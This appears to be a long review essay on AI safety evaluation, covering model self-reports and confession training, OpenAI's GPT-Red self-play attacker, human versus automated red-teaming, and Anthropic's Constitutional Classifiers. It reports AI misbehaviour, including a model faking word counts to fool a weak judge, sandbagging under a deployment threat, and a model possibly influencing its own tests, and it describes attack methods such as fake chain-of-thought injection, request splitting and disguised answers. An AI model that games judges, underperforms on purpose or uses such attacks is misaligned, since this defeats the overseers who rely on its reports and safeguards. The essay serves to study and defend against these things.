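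*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say about themselves with what they do, and its results are less encouraging. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well (a score of +0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (+0.35). Asking about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

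These findings are compatible if a model has some access to its next answer but little information about its character. The second finding matters more for foreseeing harm, because a model asked about its own weaknesses will probably describe those of AI assistants in general. That description is a reasonable place to start testing, but it may miss faults specific to that model.

Singh and colleagues found a similar vagueness in tests of whether models notice tampering. In earlier experiments, Claude models could sometimes report that something had happened when researchers altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a condition with a misleading prompt but no change to internal activity. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) often reported tampering in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish misleading prompts from altered internal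 activity. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the cause.

### Describing a tendency learned in training

Self-reports are more accurate when training has pushed a model strongly toward one kind of behavior. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make high-risk decisions or write insecure code, and the models could later describe these policies without seeing any examples of them in the prompt. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) builds on this experiment.

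Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether this extends to a model's own harmfulness. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, scored the worst of ten answers to each, and separately asked the model to rate itself on questions such as whether it was harmless or harmful. Across the 15 versions, those that gave more harmful answers also tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

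That correlation is impressive, but it mostly reflects large swings. The results for the repaired models are more worrying. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for measured harm and 0.62 for self-rated harm. After the repair, measured harm was still 0.43, while self-rated harm had dropped to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but measured harm fell by about two-fifths and self-rated harm by about three-quarters. The gap came from the two smaller sizes, since the largest model had returned almost to normal. A developer who relied on a small model's self-rating would have thought the repair worked much better than it did. Nothing in the experiment suggests deliberate concealment. Retraining may change a model's self-ratings faster than its behaviour.

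Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description. They also found that the self-description was specific to each domain, so a model that accurately reports one trained habit may not accurately report another.

Self-reports do badly among ordinary models, which differ less from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Human raters and a model judge largely agreed on which models were more guarded, but the models' own claims to be guarded had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. If the same is true of riskier traits, asking several models how careful they are would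 be almost no help in finding the most careful one.

*AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically present a correction to their own work, telling them to describe their usual behaviour and not the ideal. The models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of responses, but in actual tasks they openly admitted the error only 22.9% of the time. The study cautions that this doesn't prove a general bias towards flattering answers, partly because a model that always names its most typical behaviour will overstate how often it occurs. However, explicit admission was the most common behaviour for only one of the 14 models.

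### Training a model to confess

One response is to reward models for admitting faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a report, called a confession, that lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and receive another for admitting it.

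In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right. This could fool the judge, a weaker model that was bad at counting. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers because the model had learned to exploit it. The model's confessions improved, even though the same judge graded them, and it eventually admitted to almost every violation.

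*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might earn a model more reward than lying, even when the judge can be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, so it earns more reward on average by cheating. The model must then report on what it did. A lie in the report might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the line of code where the cheating happened, which is easy to check. As long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, the model earns more reward on average by admitting the cheating than by denying it.

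This argument applies only to faults a model can identify. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, the cause was usually genuine confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction or an error the model hadn't noticed. Confessions may therefore help more with deliberate shortcuts than with unintended harm. For example, an assistant that unknowingly pays a bill twice will probably report that everything went well.

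Confession training also appeared to backfire on a test for sandbagging, in which the developer threatens not to deploy a model that scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues checked the cases by hand and found that in most of the apparent failures the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. They regard these cases as borderline, but a developer would most want to read the missing explanation. They also concede that a confession's fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's reasoning might reveal.

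The confession experiments do not show whether a model's confessions about its own work are more accurate than its reports on another model's work. When a model confesses, it can draw on the internal activity behind its answer as well as the text. Comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of report would test self-insight, which Kang and colleagues' experiment did not do.

### A model that leaves things out

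A misaligned model, one with aims its developer didn't intend, could describe harmless weaknesses in detail and omit those it had reason to keep. Better self-awareness would make an honest model more useful, but Bozoukov and colleagues warn that it could also make such omissions easier, because a model that can describe its own abilities may be better able to conceal them during an evaluation.

Confession training gives limited protection. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that it will probably help with early systems, especially in catching blatant cheating. But the commenter argues that when a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. Barak and colleagues' example relies on the judge being able to verify an admission easily, but a denial doesn't identify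 a line of code for the judge to check.

Developers can test a model's claims instead of trusting them. If the model says it would resist a certain request, they can make the request in a separate session, as Binder and colleagues did with every prediction. If it says a particular safeguard stopped an attack, another model can write an attack that avoids that safeguard, and developers can run it on the simulated system to see whether the explanation was right. Kang and colleagues judged criticism this way, by how often the next attacks succeeded, so a plausible but useless diagnosis earned no credit.

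This works much better for a claimed weakness than for a claimed strength. If the target gave a misleading criticism, the next attack would fail, just as it would against a secure target. To catch an omission, somebody has to find the weakness independently, so developers have good reason to keep using outside critics and human testers even though the target is the better critic on average. If they keep finding faults that the target's reports leave out, the developer should stop relying on the reports, whatever the explanation. Developers could also give a copy of the model a known flaw, much as Vaugrante and colleagues did, and measure how often the copy mentions it when asked.

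Separate sessions of the same model aren't fully independent. Binder and colleagues raise the possibility that a model able to predict its own behavior could coordinate with its copies without communicating. A model from another developer is a stronger check, although it may share some blind spots.

The outcome tests also have to be trustworthy, and models now help to build them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its published report on testing the model, Anthropic says it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its own tests. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it considers dangerous, coherent goals unlikely under its current training and had found no evidence of them. The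 lack of evidence is less reassuring if any of the search for it relied on software the model had helped to fix.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in the thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised Anthropic for publishing the detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is working on mitigations. An obvious mitigation would be for people to review every change the model makes to its own tests before anyone relies on the scores, but the teams evidently didn't have time for that.

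## Attack models trained by developers, compared with human red teams

Developers who can't get good attacks out of the model that concerns them can train a separate attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an internal model that attacks the company's other models, mainly by prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training the model took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

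The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), gives a practical reason for the expense. Human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and they can't produce enough attacks for training. A model trained on a small set of attacks learns to resist those patterns but remains vulnerable to other tactics. Earlier automated attackers hadn't solved this problem. OpenAI had found that they often repeated known tactics or produced new attacks that didn't work. The company had also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for Atlas, its browser agent.

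OpenAI uses "prompt injection" broadly, to cover what it calls indirect and direct injections. An indirect injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, hoping to override a rule set by the company that runs the assistant.

### Training by self-play

Self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other, so each improves in response to the other. Some research systems have one model alternate between the two roles, but OpenAI kept them separate. The attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and the defenders were a varied group of other models.

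In each round, the training software picks a task, a defender to carry it out and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. It also sets where the attack will go. GPT-Red may alter one result returned by a tool, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's standing instructions. It receives the user's latest message and the original text it may change.

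GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets back some mix of the defender's actions, a judge's feedback and the probabilities the defender assigned to the words it produced. It can then revise the draft and try again, up to a limit, before submitting a final attack, which is the only one that counts. A set of checks, some ordinary code and some language models, rejects any attack that breaks the rules. The defender then encounters the attack in the middle of its task, and the training software adjusts both models based on what happens.

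Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in words. The following simplified formula is an illustration, not OpenAI's own:

- Attacker: choose *θ* to maximise E[*V* × *S*]
- Defender: choose *φ* to maximise E[(1 − *S*) × *T*]

Here *θ* and *φ* are the weights of the attacker and the defender, and E means the average over all the tasks, goals and opponents in training. *V* is 1 if the attack kept to the rules, *S* is 1 if it reached its goal, and *T* is 1 if the defender finished the user's task; each is 0 otherwise.

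Suppose the defender is the office assistant and the attack is valid. If the assistant sends money to the stranger, GPT-Red earns 1 and the assistant earns 0. If it ignores the hidden text and pays the genuine bill, it earns 1 and GPT-Red earns 0. If it refuses to open any invoice, the attack fails but the work is left undone, so both earn 0. Without *T*, the defender could earn a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

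The rewards differ somewhat between types of attack. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce content its developer has forbidden. In jailbreak training, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it.

In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a tactic, then recovered when the attacker found another. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones included the "fake chain-of-thought", planted text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender continues as if it had reached those conclusions itself. One of GPT-Red's creators compared this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break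 its own models*. Another research group discovered the same attack at about the same time.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept exploiting a single weakness, and OpenAI's attackers often did the same when trained against only one defender. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked on all of them. When the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones, and defenders trained against a fixed attacker were less robust than those trained by self-play, in which both sides train.

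### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections while training GPT-5.6, which had to ignore them and complete its tasks. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI calls this a flywheel, in which each model helps harden the next. GPT-5.5 was the starting point for GPT-Red, and a more robust GPT-5.6 should help train a stronger attacker. This has worked for a few releases, but there is no guarantee that defences will keep up with attacks.

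OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so those models learn to resist its attacks without learning to write them, and criminals can't use it. How much this capability restriction achieves depends on how hard the tool is to copy. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that people couldn't easily train such an attacker. That is probably true of GPT-Red, given the computing power involved. But in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a better attacker out of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that had already been through safety training. It improved even at goals that the NVIDIA researchers had left out of its training. Its targets were far weaker than GPT-5.6, so withholding GPT-Red keeps a stronger attacker out of circulation, but not the basic method.

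GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection much better than its predecessors, but the published attack success rates range from zero to almost half, depending on the attacks. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI, and The Next Web published the one for the strongest attacks.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from a 2025 competition (indirect) | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
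| New attacks by GPT-Red in a replica of that competition (indirect) | Under 4% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks (direct) | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training (indirect) | 11% to just under 50% |

The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection. The tasks were new, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks and so was familiar with their style. To get harder tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a batch of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each field and the whole field of agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software. These tests give a better idea of how GPT-5.6 would handle unexpected attacks, and it did much worse on them. It still did much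 better than an older GPT-5 model, on which more than 90% of the strongest attacks had worked.

OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best production model had four months earlier. Readers can't tell from the ratio alone how many attacks still succeed, because falls from 60% to 10% and from 0.6% to 0.1% would both count as six times fewer.

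Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a scenario that defeats one attack may defeat them all, but an attacker with a low success rate per attempt can still have a fairly high success rate per task. However, these tests left out the additional safeguards of a released product, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse.

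OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no numbers for this result.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

For the best-known comparison of GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built an internal replica of the 2025 competition, in which participants had tried to hijack AI agents by indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. Both targeted GPT-5.1, an older model, and the scenarios and goals differed from those GPT-Red had trained on.

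Much of this lead seems to come from being able to try again. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when it could write only one attack. It did far better once it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI doesn't report matching GPT-Red and the humans for time, attempts or cost, as NIST recommends when comparing a red team with a real attacker. GPT-Red had also trained against past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, so its training may well have included attacks on GPT-5.1, even though the scenarios were new.

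Training a model specifically to attack mattered more on difficult tasks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, running each attacker three times. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs built. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. By posing as a trusted administrator, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards are being tested. This shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system,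 although an ordinary attacker wouldn't have had such a good simulation.

All of these results are self-reported. OpenAI built the attacker, most of the defenders and the replica of the competition, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may find new scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

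### How much two teams would find together

Suppose the competition had 100 scenarios, of which GPT-Red broke 84 and the people broke 13. OpenAI doesn't report how many scenarios both broke, so together they could have broken anywhere from 84 (if GPT-Red broke every scenario the people did) to 97 (if there was no overlap).

If success by one side had no bearing on success by the other, the people would be expected to break 13% of the 16 scenarios that GPT-Red missed, or about two:

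1 − (1 − 0.84) × (1 − 0.13) = 0.861

Joint coverage would then be about 86%. This is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Some scenarios are probably easy for both people and models, which would increase the overlap and reduce the total. But people may also be good at the scenarios where a model fails, which would raise the total towards 97%.

On these figures, a developer with only a human team would gain at least 71 scenarios by adding GPT-Red, while adding people to GPT-Red would gain at most 13. Adding people could still be worth the money if those scenarios included the worst failures.

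The calculation above treats both percentages as shares of scenarios, as the announcement does, but the paper describes the same comparison using average attack success rates. If the 13% is an average over individual human attacks, the human red teamers may together have broken many more than 13 scenarios, and the calculation would underestimate their success. A list of which scenarios each side broke would settle this and show developers where human effort is most useful.

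Joint coverage also counts only scenarios that somebody has already written, so a tester who discovers a new type of harm adds nothing to the score.

### What people contribute and what they cost

OpenAI has long used testers from outside the company, known as external red teams. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company plans these exercises. It decides which risks to examine, recruits people with suitable knowledge and chooses which version of the model to give them. An early version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities, but it doesn't behave like the product that the public will use. Testing the released product is realistic but happens after users already have it.

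One of the main things these testers find is new types of problem. While testing GPT-4o's speech, they discovered that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This was an unintended harm that no attacker had asked for. GPT-Red is rewarded for achieving a malicious goal it has been given, so its training wouldn't encourage it to look for a fault like that.

Outside experts can also judge answers that the developer's staff can't. Ahmad and colleagues describe scientists who assessed whether OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols and what the models got wrong about laboratory safety. Other experts know about law, medicine or the politics of a particular region.

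People and models can divide the work. When testers found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the requests properly, which gave OpenAI a test it could easily repeat.

GPT-Red's reported weaknesses suggest another way to divide the work between attack models and human testers. It has had less training on attacks that unfold over a long conversation, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. Human testers will continue to cover the first two, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results promising but expects human expertise to remain very important.

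Independence is harder to secure than expertise. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. But IEEE Spectrum reports that developers tend to hire these testers as contractors under nondisclosure agreements and publish the results only in broad terms. Testers who can't publish their findings are a limited check on the company that pays them, though still more of a check than a model the company owns, such as GPT-Red.

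Human red-teaming takes time and money, and its findings can go out of date when the developer updates the model. Spending their days imagining abuse and reading the results may harm testers. Testers may also leak a working attack, or use their early access to get ahead in their own research or business. Automation reduces some of these risks, but somebody still has to read a sample of what the attack model produces.

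People also need more knowledge to judge a more capable model, and more effort to break a more robust one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attackers whose abilities stay fixed, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. This is a good reason to automate attacks on known weaknesses, but a weaker reason to stop using people to decide what counts as a weakness, because that decision doesn't require outwitting the model.

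Human teams also have blind spots. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of attacks. They found that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting in which a model is used, the type of interaction and who the user is. A reply that is harmless to a healthy adult may be dangerous to a child or someone in crisis, and a collection of single questions omits the conversation that came before each question. An attack model trained on such a collection would have the same gaps.

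### What counts as a successful attack

Ordinary code can often check whether a prompt injection worked, but the apparent success among the human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 was a grading error. Some of OpenAI's attackers also learned to exploit ambiguities in the rules. In one case, the system had forbidden certain symbols, and the attacker was credited with a success for requesting a reply in a language whose script triggered the check. At a success rate of 0.05%, one grading mistake in 2,000 attempts could double that rate or reduce it to zero.

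Harmful text is much harder to grade. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others used the definition that came with a borrowed dataset or classifier. It then ran eight automated graders from these papers on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, two older open-weight models.

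The measured attack success rate for Llama-3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. A human reader put the rate at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, which is no real difference. One classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-2 look weaker, though the gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama-3 look weaker, but most of the answers it flagged were refusals, which it flagged because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the pass mark. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

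The graders agreed unanimously on 928 of the answers, but most of these were obvious failures. The 112 disputed answers contained 39 of the 48 that the human reader considered successful. When successful attacks are rare, the grading of disputed answers can determine the result. The human labels may also be wrong because they came from one person, who couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

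The instructions given to the attacker also affect the score. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tests 45 versions of instructions rewritten from five real sets. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks per version for each of five targets, a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

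Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the harm, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. These two comparisons rest on only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused the differences. The researchers did control which area of harm the instructions named. Changing it shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. A developer comparing two models could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety.

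GPT-Red's 84% depends on human choices in the same way, because people chose the scenarios and goals. The exercise can't show that the model is free of harms that those scenarios and goals left out.

These problems make it risky to apply the comparison between GPT-Red and people to biological misuse. GPT-Red's training included some jailbreaks on biological topics, but the 84% and 13% figures cover only prompt injection. In biology, code can't check whether an answer would help someone cause harm, and a language model judge may reward an answer that only sounds expert, so someone with laboratory experience has to assess the answer.

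The wording of the goal also affects how often attacks succeed. On the largest model that Feffer and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a particular poison. The model seems well protected against a notorious danger, but other harmful requests in the same area still seem to get through. A developer who tested only the notorious danger would miss them.

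## Safeguards and training methods that models help to design

Finding an attack helps only if the developer uses it to build a better defence. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to retrain the targeted model. Anthropic also protects its models with separate filters, which learn mostly from examples written by language models. In 2026, it had AI agents invent new training methods.

### From written rules to a filter

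Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is less worrying, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

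People begin by writing a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to forbid. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

Next, a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to avoid harm, writes requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.

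The developers then use models to translate the examples into other languages, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks, much as Gopher did for Perez and colleagues in 2022.

Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block all chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore adds ordinary requests written by contractors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier built in a similar way, uses 1.26 million examples. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden category, and 17% are everyday requests.

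Finally, the developers train two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. But training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, so Sharma and colleagues introduced it gradually. If *s*ₖ is the estimate after token *k*, the value they trained on was

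(1 − *ω*) × *s*ₖ + *ω* × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

where *ω* rose from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a different, related model wrote the examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety training would have made it less likely to write questions about weapons. In the first prototype, the classifiers were themselves versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra training.

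### The first version and its testers

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems. Human testers attacked a prototype, but the cost and over-refusal figures come from an improved system that was tested only against automated attacks in the paper.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme to test the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, they submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which was too much for it to be released.

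The improved system used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its classifiers and had a much longer list of permitted content. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

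The 0.38-point figure is for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. A developer who covers more dangers can expect to block more harmless requests.

Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Four people cleared all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

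### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Both attacks worked because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer.

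These tricks also made the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheap first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage usually doesn't affect the user, because the second stage lets the exchange through.

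In the final system the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity while it writes. This costs almost nothing because the model has already done the computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

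The probe comes closest of anything in these systems to using the model to monitor itself. It detects internal patterns that tend to accompany harmful exchanges, whether or not the model would report them, and it does this without asking the model for its assessment.

The table compares the four systems that people attacked. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

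| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. That saving is probably the most important result, because a developer will be tempted to switch off a filter that adds 25% to the bill.

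The new design caused less of the fall in refusals than the usual comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests. Anthropic's more recent build of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the newer systems refused less traffic than the final one.

The evidence for greater robustness is also thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the lowest discovery rate of the four systems. But if the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage one, and discoveries happened at random, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even if it were as easy to break as the older pair, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The bounties and some of the questions had also changed, which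 makes the older results harder to compare.

No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system or the final one. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Since then, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) has reported an attack that got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%. Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak is therefore no longer very reassuring.

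### What a 0.05% refusal rate means

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests lead to 500 refusals. Most of the refused requests are probably harmless, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon.

Suppose 20 of the million requests are real attempts at misuse and the classifier catches 18 of them. The other 482 refusals are then false alarms, so only 3.6% of the refused requests were misuse. In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

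*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of requests that are misuse, *d* is the share of misuse the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests it refuses by mistake.

When *p* is tiny, the correct share depends mostly on *f*. If the classifier caught all 20 attempts, the share would rise only to about 4%. If it still caught 18 but made half as many false alarms, the share would rise to about 7%. The first version's 0.38-point increase in refusals would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million, and the prototype's 44% would mean 440,000.

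False alarms also affect some users more than others. A toxicologist might trigger this classifier every week, whereas someone planning a holiday never will. If 20,000 of the million requests concern chemistry or biology and all 482 false alarms are among them, the rate for those users is 2.4%, nearly 50 times the average. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

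The low share of correct refusals matters most when a developer wants to do more than refuse. Closing an account over a single flag would usually punish an innocent person. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who set off the classifiers repeatedly. This helps because harmless requests rarely set them off by chance. But the toxicologist's questions resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next.

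### A nuclear classifier meets real traffic

Anthropic built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, and Department of Energy laboratories. After testing Claude for a year, NNSA staff listed signs that distinguish these conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier.

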